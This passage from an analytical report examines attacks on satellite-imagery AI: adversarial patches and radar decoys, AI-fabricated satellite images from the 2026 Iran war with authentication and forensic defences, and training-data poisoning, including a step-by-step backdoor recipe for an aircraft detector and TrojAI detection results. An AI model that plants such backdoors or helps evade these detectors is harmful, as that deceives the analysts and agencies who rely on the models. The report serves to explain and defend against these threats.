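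Even that bound is probably too tight, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions, and photographs taken from the same position under different lighting are likely to give the same result. Counting each position once raises the bound to about 35 per cent. One photograph taken from closer than the simulated range did show a success, which fits the strong effect of distance.

None of these trials used a satellite. Du and colleagues present their results as evidence of a threat to satellite imagery, but their cameras were 40 to 60 metres away. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) explains that as a patch takes up fewer pixels at longer range, each pixel mixes neighbouring colours, and the fine detail that produces the effect disappears. At 30 centimetres per pixel, the roof patch from Du and colleagues'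 trial would cover about 4 pixels by 3, which leaves very little room for a pattern.

Aircraft and ships are more plausible candidates for patches, because a patch on a bomber's wing could be many metres wide. Adhikari and colleagues originally proposed this, but the outdoor trials used cars and a Jeep, so they don't show whether a patch that large would work.

### Radar

Printed patterns are useless against SAR because ink hardly changes a surface's radar echo. The pattern must be made of real objects that add, move or weaken echoes.

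The classic radar decoy is the corner reflector, three metal plates at right angles to one another. A radar pulse that enters it bounces off the plates and returns towards the sensor, so a small reflector can look as bright as a much larger vehicle. Adding a bright point to a radar image is therefore easy, but removing one is harder because ordinary cloth is nearly transparent to radar and absorbent materials work best at particular wavelengths. This probably makes decoys easier than concealment, though an attacker might also place reflectors around a vehicle so that its pattern of bright points no longer resembles the one a model learned.

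A human analyst may find such a pattern no easier to interpret than a model does, because a few extra bright points in a radar image look much like the rest of the image. In a photograph, by contrast, the analyst can see at once that a car has a sheet on its roof.

Bagley and colleagues mention that researchers have attacked recognition software for SAR. An attack on the image alone proves less for radar than for photographs, because each radar echo spreads over neighbouring pixels in a way that depends on the sensor, so the altered pixels may not match any object that someone could build. A convincing test would involve placing reflectors on the ground and taking new radar images from several angles. The radar network of Chen and colleagues, described earlier, was never tested this way.

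### Defences and what they cost

A patch with a pattern strong enough to disrupt one detector may be easy for another to find. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) trained a detector to find patches instead of vehicles. It reached an F1 score of 0.999, meaning it made almost no errors, on satellite images with ten patterns from earlier research added to them.

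Van Etten then computed 24 new patches to hide cars, vans, trucks and buses in drone images, and trained a patch detector on ten of them. Many of the 24 were partly transparent to make them less obvious. The patches lowered the vehicle detector's F1 from 0.55 to 0.38 on average, while the patch detector scored 0.68. Nineteen of the 24 patches were easier to detect than the vehicles had been without them. Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were also easier to spot.

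The patch detector mostly missed two black-and-white patches, with F1 scores of only 0.13 and 0.12, and these patches still reduced vehicle detection to 0.25 and 0.38. Van Etten suspects that they looked too different from the ten training examples. No one had designed them to evade the patch detector. An adversary who knew about it could use both detectors' scores when computing a patch, and would presumably do better still.

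The obvious drawback is having to run a second model on every image. The false alarm rate is harder to estimate, because Van Etten's tests used images that contained patches. Real patches would be so rare that false alarms on murals, awnings and solar panels could far outnumber the correct ones.

**Changing the image.** Hartnett and colleagues' resizing result suggests that shrinking the image slightly before running the detector would be a very easy defence. Shrinking removes a little detail, and small vehicles show little to begin with. But attackers have already adapted to this kind of defence. Bagley and colleagues build patches from larger blocks of uniform colour that survive resizing, and report that these work better than earlier designs against a person detector, both on a computer and in front of a camera. Earlier researchers had used similar blocks to get past defences that clean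 up the image.

In adversarial training, developers add patched images to the training set with the correct labels, so that the model learns to recognise a tank with a patch on it. They have to generate new attacks as training proceeds, which takes a lot of computing, and the model often becomes somewhat less accurate on ordinary images. None of the aerial studies above measures the extra computing or the loss of accuracy. Bagley and colleagues describe adversarial training as somewhat effective but easy to circumvent. They say the same of distillation, in which developers train a model on the softened outputs of another one. Later researchers designed attacks that got round both defences. Adversarial training may still be worthwhile against an opponent who has to guess what the model is like.

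**Certified defences** offer a mathematical guarantee against any patch up to a stated size, including one designed with full knowledge of the defence. In one approach, a model classifies 100 narrow windows of an image separately, and the label with the most votes wins. Suppose 70 votes are for "tank" and 30 for "truck", and a patch of the stated size can touch at most 12 windows. Whatever its pattern, the patch can move at most 12 votes from tank to truck, so tank still wins by at least 58 to 42.

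The guarantee holds only up to the stated size, so an attacker can defeat it with a bigger sheet. Accuracy also drops because each window shows only a small part of the object. Satellite images make both problems worse. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a patch over half of a tank leaves only about 140 uncovered pixels for the vote. Shrestha and colleagues list certified methods among the possible defences against their decals, but didn't test any defence.

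An agency can run two or three different models and check the images where they disagree. The results for unknown models suggest this would often help, since a patch that fooled one model usually had little effect on the others. However, Du and colleagues note that other researchers have already computed patches against several detectors at once.

Comparing images from several sensors can expose an object made to deceive only one. A printed patch, for example, has no effect on radar, and a corner reflector is inconspicuous in a photograph. Bagley and colleagues cite separate attacks on infrared, multispectral and radar systems, but a single object that deceives all of them is much harder to make. Allvin's point about decoys applies here, since an inflatable aircraft needs the right heat and radar echo as well as the right shape. This check requires another satellite pass or another sensor,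 and often some delay, during which a mobile launcher may leave.

How the agency combines the sensors matters as much as having them. Suppose each sensor normally finds 90 per cent of launchers, and a patch cuts the optical sensor's rate to 45 per cent. If the sensors' misses are independent, the agency finds about 40 per cent of launchers when it reports only those that both sensors find, and about 94 per cent when it reports those that either sensor finds. Requiring agreement protects well against decoys, but an adversary who wants to hide something then has to fool only one sensor. Accepting a detection from either sensor makes hiding much harder, but it lets in every decoy that fools one of them, along with nearly twice as many ordinary false alarms as a single sensor would produce.

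## Fabricated satellite images and how images are authenticated

A fabricated satellite image shows something that no sensor recorded, because somebody generated the image or altered a real one. This differs from a real image of a decoy, such as an inflatable launcher, which can deceive the person reading it but accurately records what was on the ground. A forger doesn't need to control the site, only to get the file to a person or program that will accept it as real.

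### Pasting, inpainting and whole scenes

Pasting is the simplest method. A forger can splice a truck from one image into another, or copy it to a second spot in the same image, turning a row of six trucks into seven. Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset*, made splices at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory and had to match the scales of the two images first. A truck 7 metres long covers 23 pixels at 30 centimetres per pixel. Pasted unchanged into an image at 50 centimetres per pixel, it would seem to be nearly 12 metres long.

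The edge of a pasted object can also give it away. Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDD*, a larger collection of fakes from the same laboratory, softened the edge with a gradual blend:

new pixel = *α* × pasted pixel + (1 − *α*) × original pixel

The weight *α* is 1 inside the object and falls to 0 outside it. If the truck has a brightness of 200 and the ground 100, a pixel halfway across the edge gets 150, so no sharp line remains.

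In inpainting, a generative model draws the new content. Most such models use diffusion, starting from random noise and removing it step by step until an image is left. The forger marks the area to replace and, with the model Oak Ridge used, adds a picture of the object that should go there. This model works badly unless the marked area takes up 15 to 30 per cent of the image, but a launcher covers less than a millionth of a full satellite scene, so the researchers crop a small square around the spot. A marked area of 70 by 20 pixels, for example, would take up 22 per cent of an 80 by 80 square. Software then resizes the result and puts it back into the scene.

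The researchers chose every location by hand so that the new object would stand somewhere sensible. They list this as a limitation because it helped keep their first dataset to 30 fakes. It may be less of an obstacle to a forger who needs only one fake.

Newer image editors regenerate the entire picture from a typed instruction, even for a small change. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou et al., 2026) points out that this leaves no boundary between old and new pixels for a forensic program to find.

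### Tacoma in the style of Beijing

Research on whole fake scenes goes back to *Deep fake geography* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which used a method called CycleGAN. CycleGAN trains one generator, *G*, to turn street maps into satellite images and another, *F*, to turn satellite images into maps. Other networks learn to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the generators train until those networks often fail. Training also penalises any difference between a map *m* and *F*(*G*(*m*)), the map produced by both conversions. *G* therefore has to keep roads and buildings roughly where the map puts them so that *F* can recover them.

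According to Help Net Security's *AI can alter geospatial data to create deepfake geography*, the researchers used Tacoma, Washington, as their base map and rendered it in the style of Seattle, which has similar terrain and land use, and of Beijing, which differs in both. One neighbourhood gained low buildings and greenery in the Seattle version, and tall buildings with dark shadows in the Beijing version. Its roads and building positions stayed similar in both.

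*How AI Might Fake Geographic Data* (Murrell, 2021) reports that researchers looked for ways to detect fake satellite images by comparing them with real ones on 26 measures. The fake and real images differed on 20 of these, including roof colour and the sharpness of edges.

However, an average difference between two groups of images may be little help in judging whether any one image is fake. Suppose real images have an average sharpness of 50 and fakes 55, with a standard deviation of 20 in each group. With 4,000 images of each kind, about as many as the study's dataset holds, the difference between the averages would be unmistakable. But someone who called every image above 52.5 a fake and the rest real would be right only 55 per cent of the time. Combining many measures is much more accurate.

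Arndt and colleagues trained five modern detectors on the dataset containing the Tacoma fakes. The detectors scored between 98 and 100 per cent on new images from that dataset, but only between 45 and 64 per cent on the newer fakes in *GDD*, where guessing would give 50. The detectors had apparently learned to recognise the flaws of one generator.

### The fakes of 2026

In *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, Chopra (2026) reported for the news agency AFP that fake satellite images had circulated during the war in Ukraine and the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan. The open-source researcher Brady Africk noticed more of them after the war with Iran began.

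The best-known fake came from the Tehran Times, a state-aligned daily, which published "before" and "after" pictures of what it called a completely destroyed American radar in Qatar. The pictures drew millions of views. The "before" picture was a genuine 2025 Google Earth image of a US base in Bahrain, not Qatar. The "after" picture was an AI-altered version of the same image, with a row of cars in exactly the same places. Java News' *Lufta Digjitale, si Inteligjenca Artificiale po manipulon imazhet satelitore*, an Albanian version of a Deutsche Welle fact check, adds that buildings changed shape between the two pictures and that some of the debris was cloned.

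Iran had attacked the base in Bahrain. Genuine satellite images later showed damage there, though not the damage in the fake, according to NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026). This doesn't establish what happened to the radar in Qatar, but it does show that exposing a fake image doesn't prove the attack didn't happen.

Another fake supposedly showed that American and Israeli jets had bombed the painted outline of an aircraft in Iran while the real aircraft were elsewhere. The story was plausible because Russia has painted such outlines. The analyst Tal Hagin noticed that the coordinates printed on the image were gibberish, and AFP found that it carried SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. A fake picture of burning oil fields in Qatar was easier to expose because it still had the visible mark of Gemini, Google's AI model, in the corner.

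Some altered images began as real photographs of the event. On 28 February a colour picture of a ship burning at Iran's Konarak naval base appeared on X. It closely resembled an image that Vantor, the satellite company formerly called Maxar, had released that day from WorldView-1, a satellite that records only in black and white. In SpaceNews' *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?*, Vantor's Stephen Wood says that MizarVision, a Chinese AI company, coloured the image with an AI program. The name on an account is weak evidence of who made a picture. According to Java News, somebody used a fake MizarVision account to post imagery with cloned clouds of smoke over the Ras Laffan refinery in Qatar.

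On 30 July Google added an image generator to Google Earth. Users could zoom in on a place and type what the image should show. Henk van Ess, an open-source researcher, told NPR that he had asked for images of a nuclear plant in Iran and a hospital in Gaza with a bomb crater, among other things, and that the tool had refused none of his requests. NPR easily generated an image of Kharg Island, in Iran, on fire. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), Matt Korda put a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one and challenged readers to tell them apart. Google withdrew the tool a day after its launch to work on stronger guardrails.

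These images deceived members of the public. No public report shows that one deceived an intelligence agency, though a deceived agency would have reason to keep it secret. Korda thinks such images are unlikely to start wars or influence targeting on their own. He is more worried about panic and about governments using fakes to dispute real evidence. For example, a government that had bombed a school could publish a fake image showing suspicious tunnels under the school. Jake Godin of Bellingcat, a group that investigates using publicly available information, expects that governments will also dismiss more real images as fake.

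### Which images are exposed

How easily a fake image could reach an agency depends on how the agency gets its images. For a national satellite, the government controls the spacecraft, the radio link and the ground station, so a forger would have to break into one of them or recruit an insider. That is possible, but much harder than typing a sentence into Google Earth.

Commercial images pass through more hands. Established companies deliver each image with a record of the sensor, time, exact location and chain of custody, which covers every step from order to delivery. Wood told SpaceNews that when this chain is intact, nobody outside the organisation could have touched the image. Employees still could have, as could intruders able to act as employees. Marketplaces such as SkyFi, which sells images and analysis from more than 50 providers, add another link to the chain.

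In about 2021 Mark Andress, then NGA's chief information officer, said the agency does "significant vetting" before it accepts an image, according to Breaking Defense's *NGA working with NRO to target satellite imagery ‘deep fakes’*. An engineering team certifies the images and the data attached to them, including those from foreign partners. NGA was also working on screening algorithms with the NRO, which buys commercial images on NGA's behalf. Andress gave no error rates, and his description predates the image generators of 2026.

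Open-source images are the most exposed to fabrication, since anyone can post them. They can still reach military systems such as the Maven Smart System, which includes social media posts. An analyst who doesn't accept a posted picture as proof might still order a new image because of it, or interpret a blurry official image with the posted one in mind.

A doubtful image can look credible when it comes through a photo agency. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* describes how Der Spiegel and other German newsrooms received photographs of the Iran war that were very likely AI-generated. The pictures had come through two photo agencies into the image databases the newsrooms normally use, and a photographer admitted supplying unlabelled images from a Revolutionary Guards platform. The case involved ordinary photographs, but satellite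 images could reach newsrooms the same way.

### When the real images disappeared

Fakes are easiest to expose when a real image of the same place is available. During the Iran war, such images became much harder to get for anyone outside government. Planet Labs, which runs a large fleet of imaging satellites, first delayed its images of the region by 96 hours and then by 14 days. On 4 April it told customers it would withhold them indefinitely because the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do so, as Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. The restriction covered images dating back to 9 March, and Planet expected it to last until the end of the war, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

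Vantor also limited who could use its images of the region. It denied that the government had asked for this, and Planet had said the same about its earlier delay. Planet said it delayed its images because adversaries might use them to gain a tactical advantage. This is a reasonable concern, since an attacker can learn from a fresh image of a damaged base which missiles hit.

But the same images had helped reporters establish that a precision weapon struck the school in Minab. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) quotes Carlos Gonzalez of Bellingcat as saying that even a two-week delay meant his team could not be as certain as quickly. The restriction also gave one party to the war some influence over which evidence outsiders could use to check its claims. It presumably had little effect on government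 agencies with their own satellites.

The blackout was incomplete. Researchers turned to European, South American and Asian satellites, and Airbus sold single images for a few hundred dollars, according to the newsletter Indicator. That is affordable for one disputed strike, but not for monitoring a whole country every day. Some map services also seem to have blurred sensitive sites in Kuwait. An investigator quoted by Indicator said that a blurred square shows where somebody thinks there is something to hide.

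### Hashes and signatures

An image's history matters more when analysts have no other image to compare it with. The basic tool for recording that history is a hash, a short number that software computes from a file. Changing one pixel by a single shade changes about half the bits in a common 256-bit hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If an analyst computes a file's hash and it matches the one the satellite company published, the file is identical to the company's.

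A forger could publish a hash too, so the analyst also needs to know where the number came from. In a digital signature, the satellite operator combines the hash with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the result with a matching public key:

*h* = Hash(image, time, place, sensor)

*s* = Sign(private key, *h*)

Check(public key, *h*, *s*) = valid or invalid

The hash has to cover the time and place as well as the image. Otherwise a forger could present a genuine signed picture from last year as one taken this morning.

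A digital signature can only reveal changes made after the image was signed. Signing on board the satellite therefore protects the image on its way to the ground. Signing at the ground station is easier to arrange, but if somebody altered the data before it arrived, the station would sign the altered version and every later signature check would succeed.

A signature made on board the satellite covers only the raw image, which analysts rarely use. Geometric correction moves nearly every pixel, so the corrected image has a new hash and no longer matches the signature. Each processing step therefore has to add a signed record containing the hashes of its input and output and a description of the changes made. An analyst can then follow the hashes back to the sensor.

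The European Space Agency (ESA) describes a project to authenticate satellite data at every step using hashes instead of pairs of keys, partly because a future quantum computer might break the usual keys. One way to do this is with a hash tree. Software hashes the images, then hashes those hashes in pairs until only one is left, which the operator publishes where nobody can quietly change it. Proving that a given image was among a million takes only 20 other hashes from the tree, since each level has half as many hashes as the one below and 2²⁰ is about a million.

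Another ESA-funded project, which began in June 2025, records every processing event in a public log that outsiders can verify. Grzybowski's poster also includes AI models in the history, from the foundation model to its later versions. This would help with machine-generated reads, because people could look up which model had processed an image.

A valid signature shows that the file came from someone who holds the key and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. Anyone who steals the key can sign fakes that pass signature verification. A signed image of an inflatable decoy launcher is still authentic, but the signature doesn't show that the launcher is fake. The old images used for the Minab target were probably authentic too.

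### Edit histories and watermarks

C2PA is an open standard for attaching a signed history to ordinary media files. It is named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the group of technology and media companies that developed it. A camera or editing program adds a signed record to the file, and the next program adds its own. Each record lists what the camera or program did (such as cropping or generating content), which earlier files it used, and the hash of the result.

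If Vantor's original of the Konarak picture had carried such a history and the colouring program had supported the standard, anyone could have seen that the picture began in black and white and that an AI program added the colour. But a program that doesn't support the standard adds no entry to the history, and a dishonest user can take a screenshot, which creates a new file with no history. Many websites also remove the history when users upload pictures. A missing history is therefore poor evidence of forgery, at least until nearly all genuine images have one.

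The reliability of a signed history also depends on who signed it. A forger can get a certificate and truthfully sign a statement that he exported a file from his own computer. The viewer then has to decide whether to trust the signer, much as with an unsigned image from a named source.

A watermark is part of the picture, so it can survive some changes that would remove an attached record. Google's SynthID makes small changes to the pixels of a generated image that people can't see but a matching detector can detect. When critics attacked its Google Earth tool, Google pointed to SynthID and said that anyone unsure about an image could ask the Gemini app. Korda writes that researchers quickly disproved this, and that somebody scrolling past a dramatic image is unlikely to check it anyway.

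Finding SynthID, as AFP did with the painted aircraft, is strong evidence that Google's AI produced or edited the picture. Its absence is much weaker evidence that a picture is genuine, because another company's generator wouldn't add it and a forger running an open model can leave out any watermark. A watermark also doesn't show which part of a picture, if any, is false. Somebody could use an AI editor to slightly improve the contrast of a genuine image of a bombed school, then claim the watermark proves that the bombing never happened.

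### Forensic detectors

When an image arrives without a history or a watermark, analysts can examine only the picture itself. Forensic detectors are models trained to tell real images from generated ones, for example by unusual noise or texture. They do very well on images from generators in their training data, but the survey *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) explains that they generalise poorly to others. A detector trained on images from GANs, the family that includes CycleGAN, often fails on images from diffusion models. Retraining it on diffusion models doesn't make it reliable on GANs or even on other diffusion models.

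According to *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution* (2025), a detector can recognise images from one version of a generator but miss those from the same generator trained on different data. An adversary that retrained a public model on pictures of its own bases might therefore evade a detector without intending to.

The best recent figures on detecting fake overhead images come from the *GDD* tests, published in November 2026. Arndt and colleagues trained five detectors on real images and on fakes from several generators. They then tested the detectors on fakes from generators not used in training, and on real images from new sources, which differed in things like sensor and processing.

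| Detector | Accuracy on familiar sources and generators | Fakes caught from new generators | Real images passed, familiar sources | Real images passed, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 79% | 98% | 82% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 72% | 97% | 93% |
| Co-SPY | 95% | 83% | 89% | 54% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 78% | 92% | 79% |
| UnivFD | 65% | 72% | 55% | 68% |

The four detectors that did well on familiar images missed between 17 and 28 per cent of the fakes from new generators. Co-SPY also wrongly classified 46 per cent of real images from new sources as fake. An agency that starts buying images from a new satellite company could get similar false alarms, because a detector may treat an unfamiliar camera as a sign of forgery.

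Fakes are probably also rare among the images an agency buys, so most alarms would be false, as in the launcher search. If 10 in every 10,000 images were fake, DINOv3-sup, which was the best at recognizing real images from new sources, would catch about seven of the fakes and wrongly flag about 700 real images. An alarm is therefore a poor reason to discard an image, though it does justify checking the image's history.

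Results on ordinary photographs look better. Giakoumoglou and colleagues report an average AUC of 97.4 per cent over 14 unseen generators. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real image. It can't be compared directly with the accuracies in the table, because accuracy depends on a threshold and AUC doesn't. If the scores of real and fake images followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 97.4 per cent would catch about two-thirds of fakes while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of real images. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent, it would catch a little over a third.

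Some researchers are trying to make detectors rely less on patterns specific to particular generators. *Out-of-distribution AI-generated image detection with zero-phase deconvolution for residual whitening* (2026) describes a method that removes the picture's content, then removes the patterns typical of one source from the faint noise that remains, and gives the detector only what is left. This improved results on generators the detector was not trained on, but the method is a proof of concept.

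Most of these tests measure whether a program can tell that a whole image is fake. In intelligence, the fake part may be one launcher in a large, otherwise genuine scene, so the program has to locate it. TruFor, a program that does this, was trained on a dataset of altered overhead images. It reached an F1 score of 0.95 at marking the altered pixels in new images from the same dataset, but scored 0.27 on the alterations in *GDD*. Training it on *GDD* instead raised this to 0.80, but it still performed poorly on objects copied within one image, whose pixels all come from the same camera, and on pictures that a model had regenerated entirely.

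Cropping, recompression and screenshots remove many of the traces that detectors use, as the mapping site Geoawesome notes, and most pictures on social media have been through at least one of these. Zhao told SpaceNews that detection methods based on visual flaws and statistics will probably become less reliable as fakes get more realistic.

### Shadows, orbits and second cameras

Some checks need no trained model, because the sun and the satellites keep to a timetable. The date, time and place of an image fix the sun's height and direction. On flat ground,

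shadow length = height of the object / tan(height of the sun in degrees)

A tower 20 metres tall casts a shadow about 12 metres long when the sun is 60 degrees above the horizon, and about 24 metres long when the sun is at 40 degrees. At 30 centimetres per pixel, the two shadows differ in length by about 40 pixels, which anyone can measure. Even if the tower's height is unknown, all shadows on flat ground should point the same way, and a pasted truck whose shadow points elsewhere came from another image.

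The satellite's position is just as predictable. Luke Fischer, who runs SkyFi, told SpaceNews that an analyst can compare an image's stated satellite and time with the published data on that satellite's orbit. A satellite in low orbit passes over about 7 kilometres of ground every second, so if the stated time is wrong by ten minutes, the satellite was then more than 4,000 kilometres from the place shown. Knowing the sensor also helps. WorldView-1 has no colour camera, so the Konarak picture, which is in colour, could not be an unaltered WorldView-1 image.

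A forger who alters a genuine image keeps its sun angle, orbit and other geometry. If he adds one launcher and gets its shadow right, the image passes all these checks. But reusing an old image can expose the forgery, as it did for the Tehran Times. The same cars shouldn't appear in the same places in two pictures taken months apart, so a search for earlier images of the site can reveal the source of a fake, provided the original can be found.

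Comparing a suspect image with another provider's image is usually the most convincing check. After an attack on the airport at Niamey, in Niger, on 29 January 2026, pictures circulated that supposedly showed the terminal on fire. Vantor's GeoEye-1 satellite had photographed the airport the same day. The company compared features on the ground and found that the pictures were fake and did not show Niamey's airport. Radar comparison is even harder for a forger to prepare for, because a fake photograph has no matching radar echo.

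The second image has to be independent, however. Two marketplaces may sell the same picture from the same satellite, and finding it twice proves nothing. Two genuine images from different companies can also both show the same decoy. (Checking whether an agency has read a genuine image correctly is a separate task.)

The time between images also matters, especially for objects that can move. If a disputed image from nine o'clock shows a launcher and another company's image from eleven doesn't, the first may be a fake or the launcher may have driven away. A terminal that burned in the morning still looks burned in the afternoon, so an image from the same day was enough at Niamey.

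## Tampering with training data and models

An authentic image can still lead to a false read if an adversary has tampered with the model that processes it. The tampering happens while developers are building or updating the model, long before the satellite takes the picture.

### Where a model comes from

Developers often start with a pretrained model that someone else published. They adapt it using images from government archives or public collections such as xView, and contractors draw boxes around the objects it should learn to detect. Outside companies may retrain it later, as they did with Maven's algorithms during the war in Ukraine. A saboteur at any of these suppliers could change what the model does.

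In September 2024 NGA requested bids for Sequoia, a data-labelling contract worth up to $708 million. NGA (2024) called it the agency's largest labelling effort to date and said it would support NGA Maven, among other programmes. According to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025), the start-up Enabled Intelligence won the contract in September 2025, for three years with an option for four more. NGA's *Contract Announcements* show that another company, Scale AI, had received a bridge contract for Maven's labels in July 2024, so Maven's models have probably been trained on labels from at least two firms.

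Enabled Intelligence's partners include BAE Systems and Vantor, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract*. Vantor, formerly Maxar, also sells images and automated detections to NGA. If NGA wants one supplier to check another's work, it has to make sure the same company isn't doing both jobs.

Little is public about quality control. NGA posted the full request on a classified site, and its public announcement doesn't explain how the labels will be checked. In GovCon Wire's *NGA Selects Enabled Intelligence to Provide AI/ML Data Labeling Service*, Enabled Intelligence's chief executive promises precise, unbiased labels from a "rigorously trained and skilled workforce". He doesn't give an error rate or say how many labels a second person reviews.

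### Bad labels, a damaged class and a backdoor

The crudest sabotage is to mislabel training images at random. If somebody mislabels one aircraft in five, the detector will probably get worse at finding all aircraft, and a test with trustworthy labels will show this. Developers will then know that the model is poor, though they may blame careless labelling, since honest mistakes look the same.

A saboteur can also poison a single class, for example by labelling many mobile launchers as lorries. A rare class barely affects overall recall, so testers will notice only if they score launchers separately.

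Scoring each class separately doesn't expose a backdoor, because the model works normally on every class until a chosen trigger appears. *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, by Majurski, Juba and colleagues, gives an example from NIST, the US standards institute. Someone adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares to the training data and labels each one "speed limit sign". The trained model recognises ordinary stop signs but mistakes those with a yellow square for speed limit signs.

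### A backdoor in an aircraft detector

Suppose developers have 20,000 labelled images of aircraft, of which 5,000 show a bomber. A saboteur wants the detector to miss any bomber with a white square on its wing.

1. The saboteur takes 100 of the bomber images, edits a white square onto each wing and deletes the bomber's box. The model will then train on these bombers as if they were empty tarmac.
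2. The saboteur also adds squares to some fighters and airliners but keeps their boxes. Otherwise the model might ignore every aircraft with a white marking, and somebody might notice.
3. The developers train the model as usual. It has to fit 4,900 images in which a bomber needs a box and 100 in which a bomber with a square doesn't. Afterwards an ordinary bomber might produce a raw output of 4, which converts to a score of 0.98. A square on the wing subtracts 7, which leaves −3 and a score of 0.05.
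4. Testers try the model on 1,000 new images of bombers and it finds 920, as an honest model would. None of the bombers has a white square. Even if two did, recall would fall by only about 0.2 points.
5. The adversary paints white squares on its bombers, perhaps years later, and the detector stops reporting them.

The second step copies a method researchers have used to build test models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes putting triggers on the wrong objects while keeping the labels correct, so that a model learns to respond only to the intended combination. Some of the triggers worked only in a particular colour or place. A tester who suspected a backdoor and tried ten shapes, ten colours and ten positions would have 1,000 combinations to test for each class, and could still miss the right one.

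A backdoor trigger can be a plain square because the model was trained on it, whereas an adversarial patch needs a carefully computed pattern to deceive an untampered model. Even an analyst who looks at the image may mistake the square for an ordinary marking.

### How much data an attacker has to change

Researchers have planted backdoors in models for overhead images. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022), a review, describes an experiment on UC Merced, a public collection of land-use images. The attackers added triggers to some images, mislabeled them and trained a model on them along with clean images. In another experiment, Dräger and colleagues used a mathematical tool called a wavelet transform to make the trigger less conspicuous. Their target, a model that labels every pixel, still produced accurate maps from clean images. But to set off a trigger of this kind, an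 attacker has to alter the image file while the model is in use, which an army that controls only its own ground can't do.

These figures come from ground-level photographs and video, so they are only a rough guide to satellite images. *BadDet* (2022) made detectors report a person wherever a small pattern appeared. The attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time when 10 per cent of the training images were poisoned. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead. The success rate levelled off once poisoned images made up more than 0.9 per cent of the training data, and performance on clean images stayed stable. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) reports a success rate of 86 per cent. With the same share of poisoned data, the detector's accuracy on clean images was 0.8 per cent lower than with BadDet's method.

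Other detectors have proved harder to corrupt. *BadDet+* (2026) tested earlier attacks on traffic-sign detectors and found that BadDet's method for changing an object's class worked on only two types of detector, and only when more than half the data was poisoned. It also notes that researchers define the poisoned share differently, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable.

In a collection of a million images, even 0.9 per cent is 9,000 images, a lot for one dishonest labeller to alter. Small collections are more exposed. If troops use 50 labelled images to adapt a model to a new launcher, as foundation models are meant to allow, five bad images make up 10 per cent of the set. The published percentages may not carry over exactly to such a small set, but an attacker would clearly have far fewer images to alter.

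### Who could do it

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) shows that a labeller who can change labels but not images can still plant a backdoor, at least in a model that classifies small everyday pictures. The attacker falsifies the labels of images that already share some feature. In satellite images, the feature might be a blue-roofed hangar next to the aircraft. According to Breaking Defense, Enabled Intelligence specialises in labelling for classified systems. This should keep most outsiders away from the data, but it doesn't remove the risk from an insider.

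Public data and models are easier for an attacker to reach. Some large public datasets are lists of links to images on many websites, and Reese and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy an expired web address and replace the images there. An attacker could also download a public model, add a backdoor and upload it again under a similar name. In early experiments, a backdoor could survive when someone adapted the model to a new task.

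For the backdoor to be useful in war, though, whoever plants it has to work with the people who will later paint the bombers. The attack also works only if the agency uses that model and hasn't replaced it by then. A hostile intelligence service could plausibly manage this, but a lone vandal probably couldn't.

Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". They are discussing AI in general, and none of the real incidents they list involves an intelligence imagery model. The closest is a reported case at the Chinese company ByteDance, where an intern allegedly sabotaged a model's training by altering code. An agency that found a backdoor would have good reason to keep it secret.

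### What TrojAI found

The TrojAI research programme began work in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It concentrated on inspecting finished models, because an organisation that buys a model often can't see the training data. NIST and its partners built 19,264 models, roughly half with backdoors, and research teams wrote software to identify the ones with backdoors. NIST ran this software on models the teams had never seen.

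Two methods for detecting backdoors emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the numbers inside a model, without running it on any images. It is fast and works especially well when the inspector also has the clean model from which the suspect one was adapted, but it works less well on larger models. Trigger inversion, much like the computation of an adversarial patch, searches for a small pattern that changes the model's answer on many images. If the search finds one that is unusually small and effective, the model probably has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the more successful method, though it takes much more computing.

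The round most relevant to satellite images, held in 2023, included detectors trained on aerial images and others trained on artificial street scenes, according to NIST's *object-detection-feb2023*. Triggers could change an object's class, delete its box, move the box or create a false one. The best team's suspicion scores separated backdoored models from clean ones with an AUC of 0.926 across both kinds of image.

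If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, software this good would catch about two-thirds of backdoored models while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of clean ones. An agency that checked 200 models, one of them backdoored, would get about ten false alarms and have a one-in-three chance of missing the backdoor.

An agency would probably do worse than that. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, the teams in this round could practise on 128 models, half of them poisoned. NGA won't have 64 examples of an adversary's work to practise on. Reese and colleagues also found that the software easily overfitted to one round, and that its performance depended heavily on details such as the training settings and the type of trigger.

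Some false alarms pointed to real weaknesses that nobody had planted. If cows always appear on grass in the training images, a model may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut like a backdoor. The model is unsafe either way, so it may not matter much to a buyer whether the flaw was deliberate.

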